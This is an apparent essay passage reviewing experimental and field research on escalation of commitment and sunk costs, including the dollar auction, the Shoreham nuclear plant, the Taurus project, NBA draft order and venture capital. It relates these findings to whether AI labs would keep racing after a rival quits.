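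Later attempts to replicate Staw's result have been less successful. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) got mixed results when they tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, partially supported Staw's findings. Personal responsibility probably does make some people keep investing in failing projects, but less reliably than the original experiment suggests.

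If people persist with a failing project because they were responsible for starting it, an organisation could have someone else decide whether to continue it. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation because most of the research behind it had used students. The results supported it only under some conditions, and did not support a related recommendation to reduce the risk that the project will fail.

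### Money already spent

The best-known experiment on sunk costs involves a rival. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling its own radar-invisible plane, which was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would still spend the last tenth of the budget. Another group read about the same rival plane, but their company had not yet spent anything on developing one. When an employee suggested using the last $1 million of their research money to build a radar-invisible plane, only 10 of 60 students agreed.

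In this story the rival has already won, which is one of the four ways a rival threat can weaken, and 85 percent of the people whose plane was nearly finished chose to continue. Both groups had heard about the rival, so the comparison shows how past spending affects the decision after a rival has won. It can't show how many people the rival's success discouraged, because the experiment had no group without a rival.

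The groups differed in more than spending. One had its own, nearly finished project, while the other had an employee's idea for a plane that would cost a tenth as much and might therefore be worse. Arkes and Blumer checked whether the lower price mattered by raising it to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 people agreed to fund the plane. But this also raised the amount still to be spent from $1 million to $10 million, which is a good reason to refuse.

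Past spending seems to affect people's forecasts as well as their choices. Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 when the plane was nearly finished and 34 when work had not started. The researchers could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or followed from their decision to do so. In either case, managers who apply a forward-looking rule can leave sunk costs out of their calculations and still be influenced by them, because the benefits they expect from finishing are already too high.

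People may be less inclined to persist with a failing project when they don't imagine themselves in charge of it. When the story described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) wanted it to finish the plane, compared with 85 percent of those who imagined running it. That is still far more than the 2 in 37 who wanted the same company to start one. A similar change to a question about ski trips made no difference, so Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about the effect of personal involvement.

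These choices were all hypothetical, but one of their experiments used real money. They randomly gave some buyers of a $15 theatre season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 group. The difference disappeared over the last five plays. The evidence is modest, because the experiment had only 54 people and the early difference only just passed a lenient statistical test, but it suggests that the influence of a payment fades.

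Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly by people's dislike of appearing wasteful, which can put them off a purchase that makes an earlier one look foolish. In another story, students imagined owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's better press for $10,000. If the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77 percent bought the press. If it had just spent the $200,000 on a new press of its own, only 53 percent did, although the competitor's press was 50 percent faster and cost half as much to run.

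The other part of their explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose losing x million dollars causes pain equal to √x. For a company that has lost nothing, losing $1 million causes a pain of 1. For a company that has already lost $9 million, losing another million adds only √10 − √9, or about 0.16.

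Suppose that this second company can spend its last million on a plane that will bring in either $10 million, which lets it break even, or nothing. Let q be the chance of success. If the company stops, its pain is 3. If it continues, its expected pain is (1 − q) × √10, which is less than 3 when q is above about 5 percent. Judged by money alone, spending the $1 million is worthwhile only when q is above 10 percent. The square root is an illustration, but with any curve of this general shape, people who are already behind accept worse odds.

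Reviews of many experiments confirm that the sunk cost effect exists and varies in size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and found a large average effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) analysed 98 effect sizes and also found clear evidence of the effect, particularly among students and young people.

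Roth and colleagues also list experiments that found no sunk cost effect. Most players of a computerised treasure hunt ignored what they had paid to reach an island when they decided whether to keep digging. In Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. It is unclear whether expertise reduces the effect. In one study, people familiar with the type of decision showed no effect, but across the whole set of experiments Roth and colleagues found no evidence that familiarity with economic decisions reduces it. Arkes and Blumer had tried their ski-trip question on students in an economics class who had already studied sunk costs that term, and the students did no better than anyone else.

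### Nearness to completion

A project that has used up 90 percent of its budget is usually about 90 percent finished, so when an experiment varies only one of these figures, participants can infer something about the other. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two independently. Some participants read about a project that was nearly complete with much of its money unspent, and others read about one that had spent heavily but still had most of the work ahead. Their willingness to continue depended on how much of the work was complete, and the amount spent made little difference. If the same was true of Arkes and Blumer's experiment with the radar-invisible plane, part of the effect they measured was a wish to finish the plane.

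Time already spent on a project may affect decisions to continue in the same way as money already spent. *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue* (Dredge, Delgado and colleagues, 2018) varied time spent and completion separately and found no significant effect of either, though decisions were more closely related to how near the project was to completion. The null result is weak evidence because it comes from one small study, presented as a conference poster.

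A preference for finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible, because the remaining cost is small and many projects are worth nothing until they are done. It becomes a bias when people pay more for the last step than the finished product is worth to them, as they would by finishing a plane that nobody will buy.

Being close to finishing a project may also affect what managers tell others about it. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, that link a project's level of completion to further investment and to willingness to conceal bad news about the project. The studies suggest that the manager of an almost finished project is a poor choice to report that it is no longer needed, though there is no evidence that being close to a bomb made General Groves guarded about the Alsos findings.

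### Continuing as an action

When things go badly, people feel they ought to do something. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) suspected that this might push managers towards continuing failing projects, because in most escalation experiments continuing means authorising more money, which feels like doing something.

They adapted the story of the radar-invisible plane. Three years into a six-year project, with half of the $10 million budget spent, another firm launches a similar product with a much better design. In one version, the budget needs renewing, and the project ends unless the manager authorises more money. In the other, the company has already set aside the whole budget, and the project continues unless the manager stops it. Participants rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100. The last column shows Cohen's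 d, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Experiment | People compared | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 168 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 198 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 152 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

The first experiment used students in Hong Kong, and the next two used American online workers. The difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Combined, the four experiments give an effect size (d) of 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53. This means that if we picked one person at random from each version, the person whose version made continuing the action would be more willing to proceed about 60 percent of the time.

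Feldman and Wong found that participants were keener on a project when it would end unless they renewed it than when it would continue by default. This counts against the expectation that managers become more sceptical when a project needs their renewal. But participants had to give a rating, while in a real organisation some projects would end because nobody got round to renewing them.

The pressure to act depends on earlier bad results. Feldman and Wong build on an earlier study in which people compared two football coaches who had each lost a match, one after changing the team and the other after leaving it alone. When people knew nothing about earlier matches, 78 percent thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When the teams had also lost their previous matches, only 31 percent did. Managers of a project that is going well feel no such pressure to act, and if they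 do nothing, the project usually continues.

### Which causes matter most

No single experiment can rank these causes, because each uses its own story and measure. The largest gap, 85 versus 17 percent for the radar-invisible plane, comes from changing spending, completion and ownership of the idea all at once. A 2012 meta-analysis of the escalation literature by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues covers project features, the decision-maker's psychology, and social and organisational pressures. Roth and colleagues cite it in noting that sunk cost is only one of these drivers.

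Past spending and nearness to completion have held up best as a pair of explanations for persistence, though how much each contributes is uncertain. Personal responsibility has the most famous experiment but a weak replication record. Four experiments consistently found that framing continuation as an action affects persistence, but all four come from the same two researchers, and the effect is fairly small.

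### The dollar auction

In all of these experiments, the rival exists only in a written scenario. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which the rival is another player. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his bid and gets nothing. Shubik advised playing it with a large crowd at a party, before people start to calculate, according to Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

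*The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) identifies two turning points in the bidding. The first comes when A has bid 50 cents and B, at 45 cents, must decide whether to raise. If B does, the two bids will total more than a dollar and the auctioneer will make a profit. The second comes when A has bid a full dollar. B can no longer make money, but he would lose less by winning than by dropping out. The table extends Costanza's example to later bids, in steps of 5 cents.

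| Highest bid | Bidder who must decide | If he quits | If he raises and wins | If he raises and then loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $0.50 | B, at $0.45 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 | −$0.55 |
| A, $1.00 | B, at $0.95 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 | −$1.05 |
| B, $1.05 | A, at $1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 | −$1.10 |
| A, $2.00 | B, at $1.95 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 | −$2.05 |

In every row, raising costs the bidder 10 cents more than quitting if he loses and leaves him 90 cents better off if he wins. Let V be the value of the prize and w the chance that the other bidder gives up after the raise. Raising is better than quitting when

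wV − (new bid) > −(old bid)

which means

w > (new bid − old bid) / V

With these steps the threshold is 0.10 / 1.00, or 10 percent, whether the bidding is at 45 cents or $1.95. A bidder who thinks his opponent has a better than 10 percent chance of giving up should therefore raise. The calculation leaves out money already committed, as an economist would recommend, yet bidders who follow it still both end up bidding more than the prize is worth. If the bidders are making a mistake, it is in their estimate of w, the chance that the opponent gives up, because each hopes the other is about to give up while the other is making the same calculation about him.

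If both bidders are rational and each has a 10 percent chance of quitting at every turn, neither can do better by changing strategy, because quitting and raising have the same expected payoff. Starting from bids of 45 and 50 cents, it takes 12 more raises for both to pass a dollar, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 percent. Rational bidders can therefore both bid more than the prize is worth, but they usually stop before that.

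Shubik thought that the auctioneer in a dollar auction might collect more than a dollar on average, even from rational players. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that this cannot happen in any equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. When only two bidders remain, their expected profit can fall to zero. If a third stays in and the lowest bidder keeps bidding above the other two, all three can expect a profit.

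Limited money also changes how players should bid. If two bidders have $2.50 each, both know it, and neither bids when passing would be just as good, the first should open at 60 cents and the second should not bid. Costanza points out that two players who understood the game could agree that one will bid 5 cents and share the 95-cent profit with the other. The equivalent for two countries in a race is a deal on limits, but Costanza doubted the superpowers trusted each other enough to make one.

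### What bidders were trying to do

Real bidders bid more than this theory predicts. Costanza reports that games almost always end well above a dollar. The psychologist Allan Teger ran the auction many times in laboratories and classrooms and published the results in 1980 as *Too Much Invested to Quit*. People started bidding for various reasons, but as the price approached a dollar, their motives changed and became more alike. They wanted to show that they were the best, avoid the embarrassment of quitting, punish the other bidder for drawing them in, or recover their money.

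Teger's bidders kept going after the bids passed a dollar, when they could no longer profit from winning it. Their reasons changed from making money to recovering part of it, saving face and punishing the opponent. This is replacement of rationale, keeping a project while changing the reason for it, in an experiment that lasts a few minutes. The example is imperfect because recovering part of one's money is a real benefit, and the calculation above shows that it can justify another bid, though saving face and punishing the opponent are harder to defend.

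Each bidder also felt that the other was forcing them to continue and must be crazy to go on, without seeing that the other felt the same about them. Costanza saw a similar attitude between the United States and the Soviet Union. Expertise gave little protection, as heads of department and experts on game theory were among those who bid more than a dollar at university seminars. Classes of military cadets bid much like other groups, but their audiences cheered the bidders on past a dollar and asked for more auctions. Experience of the game may be more useful than expertise. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, describes experiments with a $20 bill in which people did better after playing the game or learning from others who had.

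There is evidence of the same drift outside the classroom, among people bidding real money. In a penny auction, bidders pay a nonrefundable fee for each bid. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* compares how often such auctions ended with how often they should have ended if bidders ignored past fees. The two rates were close early on, but people became less willing to let an auction end the longer it ran. In the later stages, each 75-cent bid had an expected return of only 18 to 24 cents.

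### The heat of competition

People may also bid too much because competing excites them. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) describes an executive business class in which two people bid for a $20 bill until one won it for $2,000 and the other owed $1,950. The winner said afterwards that "my ego took over", and the loser reported caring more about winning and not giving up than about the consequences.

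A class exercise that went wrong is only an anecdote, but Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan had studied the question more systematically. They looked at the fibreglass cows that Chicago displayed in its streets in 1999 and then auctioned for charity. The 75 cows auctioned online sold for an average of $18,051, against an estimate of $3,217, and the 65 auctioned live averaged $32,300, against an estimate of $4,081. The high prices alone are weak evidence, because the estimates may have been too low and some buyers were presumably being generous.

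Malhotra and Murnighan therefore looked at when bidders exceeded limits they had set for themselves, and compared three explanations. Rational bidders would exceed a limit only for strategic reasons, such as learning from other people's bids what a cow was worth. Escalating bidders would be more likely to exceed it if they had invested more time. Bidders excited by competition would exceed it near the end of the auction, when only a few rivals remained. Ku reports considerable support for competitive excitement, some for escalation, and little for rational bidding.

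Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, developed this into a general theory that rivalry and time pressure raise arousal, which makes people think less carefully and fall back on habit. Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, later measured people's motives during online auctions. Their desire to win, even when winning was costly and brought no strategic benefit, was strongest when head-to-head rivalry and time pressure coincided.

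*Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found in an archival study and a laboratory experiment that rivalry increased risk-taking. People facing a rival were more aroused and more focused on what they could gain. The studies could instead have shown that rivalry makes people more cautious, since threatened people often retreat to what they know.

These findings apply best to a close race with a deadline. An auction ends when the rival drops out, and nobody in the cow auctions or the dollar auction kept raising his own bid after everyone else had stopped. The experiments help explain why two competitors would both go too far and why a leader might doubt the sincerity of a rival who offers limits, but they cannot explain why the Manhattan Project continued without a German competitor. If anything, the theory of competitive arousal predicts that people will calm down once they know the rival has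 gone, unless they find another one.

### A failing project and a lapsed reason

Most of these experiments use students or online workers who decide alone, in a few minutes, about hypothetical money. Roth and colleagues found that students are especially prone to the sunk-cost effect, which suggests that the experiments exaggerate its influence on older managers. But the participants have no career, suppliers or supporters in Congress that depend on the project, and such pressures could make stopping much harder. Field researchers have looked for these pressures in real organisations, including banks and a nuclear power plant.

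The more serious difference is that the projects in the experiments are failing, while a project in a race may be working as planned when the argument for it changes. Staw's students learn that their division is doing badly, and the makers of the radar-invisible plane learn that their product is inferior. The engineers in a race may be meeting every target when they learn that the rival has given up.

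Self-justification should be weaker when the rival threat fades but the project is going well. Someone who started a project to beat a rival can truthfully say that the decision was reasonable at the time, and has no bad result to justify. The exception is a person who expects others to call the spending wasteful if the product is never used, as James Byrnes feared in 1945. The effects of sunk costs and nearness to completion don't depend on failure, and success might strengthen them, because a project that meets its targets gets closer to the end. The push towards action that Feldman and Wong describe would disappear without bad news, leaving managers content to let the project run.

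None of the investment experiments described here tests these predictions, because none changes the reason for a project while keeping its performance the same. The closest parallel comes from research on sales techniques. In what psychologists call low-balling, a salesman gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount and then withdraws the discount. Having agreed, the customer is more likely to buy at full price than if the discount had never been offered. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from sunk cost, since the customer has paid nothing yet and would lose nothing by walking away. The technique is relevant to a race because it shows that a commitment can outlast the inducement that produced it, even when no money has been spent. The parallel is limited, however, because buying a car is a small, private decision and the salesman is still there pressing for the sale.

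A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could tell all participants that their project exists because a rival is developing the same dangerous technology. Half would then learn that the rival had quit, and half that it was still competing. Within each half, some would hear that their own project was on schedule and others that it was failing. If participants with a successful project were nearly as willing to continue after the rival quit as when it was still competing, that would be evidence that people can lose the race rationale without becoming much less willing to continue. The researchers would also have to ask a separate group, with no project under way, whether to start one after the rival had quit. Otherwise they could not tell whether participants continued because of their earlier commitment or because they thought the technology was worth having.

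## Field studies of organisations that could not stop

The students in Staw's experiment could move money between divisions without asking anybody. A company that wants to end a project usually has to persuade directors, contractors and regulators, some of whom would lose from its ending. Researchers studying escalation in the field can observe these pressures, but they lack a laboratory's controls, so most of their findings have more than one possible explanation.

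### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent more than 20 years on the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York and never ran it commercially. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) used the case to examine a temporal model of escalation, in which the forces that sustain a project change as it ages. Expected profits sustain it at first. After bad news, managers want to justify their decision, and then to avoid losing face. Eventually so many budgets and organisations depend on the project that it can continue even if few people still believe in it.

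Sources differ on the first cost estimate, perhaps because LILCO enlarged the design. Ross and Staw give $75 million, a New York appeals court gave $124 million in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987), and Mazza (1980), reporting for the Daily News, counted from $261 million. The later figures leave no doubt that the cost rose.

| Date | Estimated or actual cost | State of the project |
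|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 | $75–124 million | Approved, with opening planned for 1973 |
| Before the 1980 revision | $1.6 billion | Under construction since 1973 |
| 1980 | $2.2 billion | State regulator looking into mismanagement |
| 1987 | Over $5 billion | Still not in commercial operation |
| Final | $5.6 billion | Closed, at a further cost of $965 million |

The plant's economics looked good in 1965. The first serious warning came in 1968, when LILCO's vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the plant because economic and regulatory conditions had worsened. The board instead authorised enlarging the reactor from 540 to 820 megawatts. Construction was still five years away, so sunk costs can hardly explain this decision, and the board was probably just optimistic. LILCO did not enlarge the containment area to match, and workers later got in one another's way.

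LILCO did pause once, in August 1971, when it halted engineering and procurement after a court decided that a new environmental law applied to nuclear regulators. It did not study whether a halt was wise. The engineering was 55 percent complete, although LILCO had meant to reach 80 percent without interruption. When planning resumed a year later, the main contractor, Stone and Webster, assigned new and relatively inexperienced engineers, and LILCO had lost its priority with suppliers. The pause delayed the plant and raised its cost, and nobody used the time to reconsider whether to build it.

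Construction began in June 1973 on a schedule that needed two shifts. The unions refused to work the second, but LILCO kept the schedule. In 1976 a task force dramatically improved the piping work in one part of the reactor building. LILCO disbanded the task force that December, Stone and Webster did not adopt its methods, and within a month progress was worse than before. A psychologist might say that managers who had chosen the plant saw each setback as temporary. The court described what LILCO did but said little about why, so plain incompetence could explain much of this stage equally well.

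The social pressure is easier to see. In 1979 New York's Public Service Commission, which decides what utilities may charge, began investigating whether LILCO's spending had been prudent and could therefore be recovered from its customers. Abandoning the Shoreham plant during the investigation would have looked like admitting that the spending had been a mistake, so even managers who had lost faith in the plant had a reason to defend it.

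By the 1980s the obstacles to stopping were institutional. Writing off billions for a plant that earned nothing could have ruined LILCO. Stone and Webster had little to lose from delay because its cost-plus contract covered its costs and added a fee. In 1985 the commission barred LILCO from charging customers for about $1.4 billion of the cost. The Christian Science Monitor, in *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*, called the penalty unprecedented, which suggests that for most of the project LILCO could expect its customers to pay for nearly everything.

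By the late 1980s, LILCO needed New York State's help to reach a financial settlement that would let it abandon the Shoreham plant. According to the New York State Comptroller, the legislature gave a new public body, the Long Island Power Authority, the power to buy LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant. The authority began work in January 1987, and LILCO agreed with the state to abandon Shoreham two years later.

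A project can lose a lot of money even if every decision to continue it was rational. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, give the example of a film with a budget of $150 million and expected revenue of $200 million. Partway through, the studio has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million. It should finish, because the expected revenue exceeds the remaining cost and an unfinished film is worth nothing. The studio will still lose $85 million overall because its original forecast was wrong.

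This defence gets weaker with each use. Suppose a finished plant is worth $3 billion and its managers believe every year that they need only $1 billion more. By their own figures they will be right to continue every year, and there is no limit to what they can spend. A race can go wrong in the same way if a lab estimates every year that its rival is just behind. The remedy in both cases is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened, but the court found little sign that LILCO evaluated its major decisions at all.

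Shoreham's last stage would recur at an AI lab only if stopping destroyed most of the value of what the lab had built. That is less likely at a lab than at a nuclear plant, because a lab can move its chips to other work. But a lab that has promised years of payments for data centres may need its next model to sell well enough to cover them, which would put it closer to LILCO's position.

### Expo 86 and the problem of famous failures

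An earlier study, *Expo 86* (1986), describes how British Columbia went ahead with a world's fair in Vancouver while the projected loss rose from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million in 1985. The provincial government had fixed the opening date and promised the fair publicly, so it came under social pressure early. Here too, the escalation may have an innocent explanation. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a model of repeated funding decisions in which escalation occurs even though nobody makes a decision error.

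Large computer projects follow a similar course. In *Rethinking Project Escalation*, Berente, Salge and colleagues (2022) compared 15 published cases and concluded that decision-makers used different justifications at different stages. This replacement of rationale resembles the Pentagon's changing arguments for a nearly constant number of missiles.

These cases have the same selection problem as the famous weapons programmes, so they cannot show how often projects escalate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* cites a survey in which information systems auditors estimated that 30 to 40 percent of all computing projects escalate to some degree. If they are right, most projects do not escalate, even in a field researchers consider especially prone to it. However, the estimate covers all projects, including those that never gave anyone a reason to stop.

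### New managers and old loans

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) used nine years of data from 132 California banks to test whether replacing the original decision-makers helps an organisation stop. When a bank expects a borrower to default, it sets aside money for the loss, called a provision. When it gives up on the loan, it writes the loan off. They predicted that banks would do more of both after their senior managers left.

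Manager turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs. The researchers also tested whether losses were driving managers out, and found that neither measure predicted turnover. The bank study is stronger evidence than any single case because it covers banks that changed their managers and banks that did not, over the same period.

The finding still doesn't prove that the old managers were protecting themselves. Camerer and Weber point out that people can honestly disagree about how good a loan is and change their minds slowly. A manager who approved a loan presumably thought well of the borrower, while a successor starts without that opinion. If this fully explains the finding, self-justification plays no part, but replacing the manager works just as well.

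Another explanation is that a new manager gains by declaring losses early, while everyone will blame the predecessor, and may therefore write off loans that would have recovered. This matters more for anyone who wants to use leadership change as a remedy, because the bank would stop sooner without getting better at deciding when to stop. It is hard to distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to stop without knowing how the loans would have turned out.

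Writing off a loan is also a small decision compared with ending a race, because a bank has thousands of loans and can operate without any one of them. The finding would apply to an AI lab only if the new chief executive had neither made the earlier decisions nor shared the old one's beliefs about the rival. A board that considers the race essential will probably appoint someone who agrees.

### The chief executive who waited three years

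Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in November 1989 and inherited Taurus, a project to replace paper share transfers with a computer system. He had the doubts about it that a new leader is supposed to bring, but for a long time they made no difference. The exchange had already abandoned Taurus once, in March 1989, and then revived it with a compromise design after considering 17 designs.

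MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Rawlins claimed to have been sceptical of Taurus from the day he arrived. When he asked about the project, colleagues told him it was in good hands and he should leave it alone. He concentrated on restructuring the exchange, which was the job it had hired him to do. In August 1991 the exchange asked the consultants Coopers & Lybrand to review Taurus, although one of the firm's partners was already overseeing it. They concluded that the project was feasible but would finish a year later than the most recent estimate, and the board kept funding it.

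By mid-1992 the exchange had spent £14 million on modifying a software package, a job its staff had expected to cost £1 million, and the work was half done. Rawlins refused a request for 18 more consultants and brought in a different firm, Andersen Consulting, which reported in December that the design was still incomplete and that Taurus would take three more years. He then had Coopers look again, because he expected the board to dismiss Andersen's verdict unless Coopers shared it. Coopers largely agreed with Andersen. In March 1993 the board cancelled Taurus and Rawlins resigned. The exchange had spent over £80 million, and firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million.

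This account relies heavily on Rawlins, who had good reason to present himself as an early doubter. One observer recalled that he always seemed to want to distance himself from Taurus. Even so, the dates show that Rawlins, a new chief executive with no responsibility for the original decision, presided over the project for more than three years. A successor may inherit the goal along with the project. Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* that earlier research had neglected where a decision-maker's goal came from. Rawlins had the authority to question Taurus but no instruction to do so. At an AI lab, a change of leader is more likely to help if the board asks the new leader to re-examine the race rationale and report back by a set date.

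### Basketball players and their draft numbers

Professional basketball offers a cleaner test, because performance is public and the initial commitment can be measured by a player's position in the draft, where National Basketball Association (NBA) teams take turns choosing new players each year. A team commits more to an early pick, both in salary and in the other players it gives up. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, asked whether draft order still affected a player's time on court once his performance was known.

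They studied players from the 1980 to 1986 drafts and controlled for the previous season's scoring, "toughness" (such as rebounds and blocked shots) and "quickness" (assists and steals), and for injuries, trades, position and the team's winning record. Players drafted earlier still got more time on court. They also stayed in the league longer and were less likely to be traded.

Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear under better controls. They collected data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and first reproduced the original result. Then they considered other reasons early picks might play more. Weak teams get the early picks, so the substitutes for those players may be bad. First-round players may have guaranteed contracts, which make them cheaper to use. And a high pick may really be better than his statistics suggest. The researchers controlled for the substitutes'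 performance, whether a player was picked in the first round, and an outside expert's pre-draft ranking. The effect of draft order remained, but it faded sooner.

To separate information from commitment, they used a calculation in two stages:

1. Predicted performance = the best estimate from past performance, draft number and other controls
2. Minutes played = a × predicted performance + b × other controls + c × draft number

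The first stage accounts for whatever draft number reveals about ability. If teams used draft number only as information, c should be zero in the second stage. The table shows how many fewer minutes a player got per season for each place later he was drafted.

| Analysis | Second season | Fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 |
| Camerer and Weber, same method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, two stages | 14 | 2 |

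In the last row, the effect is statistically significant only in the second and third seasons, but it is still large enough to matter. In the second season, a player drafted 20 places ahead of another with the same predicted performance gets 280 more minutes, or nearly three and a half more minutes in each of 82 games.

Some rival explanations remain. Teams may play a famous rookie because fans buy tickets to see him, and Camerer and Weber could not find a usable measure of popularity with fans. Teams may also be slow to change their minds about a player, regardless of how early they drafted him. The team that drafts a player is likely to be the one that overrates him most, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize. University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) looked instead at salary, which, unlike draft order, matters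 again every season. It reports that of two players who performed equally well, the better paid one played slightly more.

The basketball result is surprising because the usual causes of escalation are mostly missing. Teams get statistics after every game, owners work closely with the managers who choose players, and rivalry with another team is no reason to play a mediocre draft pick. If commitment distorts decisions even there, it could distort them more at a lab, where it is harder to tell whether a research programme is succeeding. A direct test at a lab would compare two programmes with equal prospects and check whether the one that had already cost more got more chips. That would show whether the lab favours projects it has spent more on, but not whether it would stop them all if its rival dropped out.

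### Investors who keep funding weak companies

Venture capitalists fund young companies in successive rounds and can stop at each one. They are experienced, face competition and have a strong interest in profit. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, found that political and institutional pressures still led them to avoid ending unsuccessful investments. Expected returns declined with each round, yet investors became less likely to end an investment for poor performance. They wanted to look good to their colleagues and were reluctant to admit defeat.

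Falling expected returns here count against selection, the usual innocent explanation for such a pattern. Under that explanation, a company that reaches its fifth round should be stronger because it has survived four earlier chances to fail. It is harder to rule out that investors gain something else by continuing, such as a reputation for loyalty that attracts founders and partners, in which case continuing with a bad investment might still make sense for them.

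Investors may also find it harder to stop when they are close to the company. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* followed 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies and found that domestic investors had a strong tendency to escalate. It compared them with cross-border investors, who differ in their emotional, social and institutional ties. The two groups may also choose different companies, so distance is only one possible reason for any difference between them.

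In *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found no differences in how well venture capital firms managed their successful investments, but significant ones in how well they ended failing ones. Firms with more experience and less organisational slack did better. Slack means spare resources, which can let a firm put off an unpleasant decision. The ability to stop at the right time predicted long-run performance.

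These investors were acting against their own financial interest. An AI lab's investors would face a different choice if its rival dropped out, because less competition might make the lab a better investment. Investors could use funding rounds to stop a lab that was losing money, but they would stop a profitable and dangerous one only if they bore some of the danger or cared about it for other reasons.

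### Which organisational causes have the most support

Sleesman, in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, summarises a 2018 review of this research that he wrote with Anna Lennard, Gerry McNamara and Donald Conlon. The studies range from government agencies to climbers on Mount Everest, and positivity was the factor that appeared most consistently. At one English hospital, unsafe practices continued for more than ten years despite patients' complaints, rising death rates and outside investigations. The hospital's culture strongly emphasised optimism, and staff focused on good news and dismissed evidence of mistakes.

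Several studies also support the role of identity, at least among entrepreneurs, who tend to persist when they see a business as part of themselves. Sleesman describes only one study of the pressures around a chief executive, in which managers reinforced failing strategies because they were afraid to disagree openly and outside analysts praised the leader as bold. The effect of these pressures is plausible, but less well established than the effect of optimism.

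Optimism might lead a lab to underestimate the danger of its own systems, but it should also make the lab readily believe that its rival has fallen behind. The optimism finding would explain why a lab continues only if its staff were optimistic about their own work and pessimistic about everyone else's. The identity finding applies more easily, since any founder could come to see keeping the lead as a personal mission.

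### How organisations get out

Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 information systems auditors about projects that had recovered or ended. Their questions covered 12 factors from earlier research, none of which always turned a project around. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants started the change. Auditors may be more likely to remember cases where auditors helped, so the study is better evidence that such people can start a reversal than that they usually do.

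*De-escalating information technology projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) traces how Denver International Airport abandoned its automated baggage system in four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the course, finding an alternative and managing the exit. Denver had ordered the system for $175.6 million in April 1992, two years into building the airport. It was meant to carry a bag between any two points in under 15 minutes, using 3,100 independent carts.

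In April 1994, with the airport already six months late, the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. The baggage system had so many faults that the testers had to stop, and reporters saw clothes lying under the tracks. The mayor, Wellington Webb, postponed the opening indefinitely, but still said the airport would not open until he had seen the system work.

He re-examined that position because the delay was costing about $1 million a day, largely through the airport's bond repayments. The city shifted its attention from how to finish the baggage system to how to open the airport, which was an easier problem to solve. A consultant supported the old-fashioned alternative of having workers move the bags with tugs and carts.

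United Airlines had put a lot of work into an automated system for its own concourse and tried to block the change to a manual one. After negotiations, the city let United keep the same contractor and build a smaller automated system there. City officials blamed the contractor for the failure and called the manual system a temporary backup, so they never had to admit that the original decision had been wrong. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and close to $2 billion over budget.

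The same phases fit Taurus, where Rawlins proposed keeping the old clearing system and building a simpler replacement, and offered himself to the board as a scapegoat. But researchers derived the phases from one project that was eventually stopped and applied them to another, without comparing either to projects whose managers went through the early phases and carried on. The later phases can also be slow. In January 1997 an independent firm concluded that California's child-support computer system could probably never be fixed, but the state did not cancel it until November.

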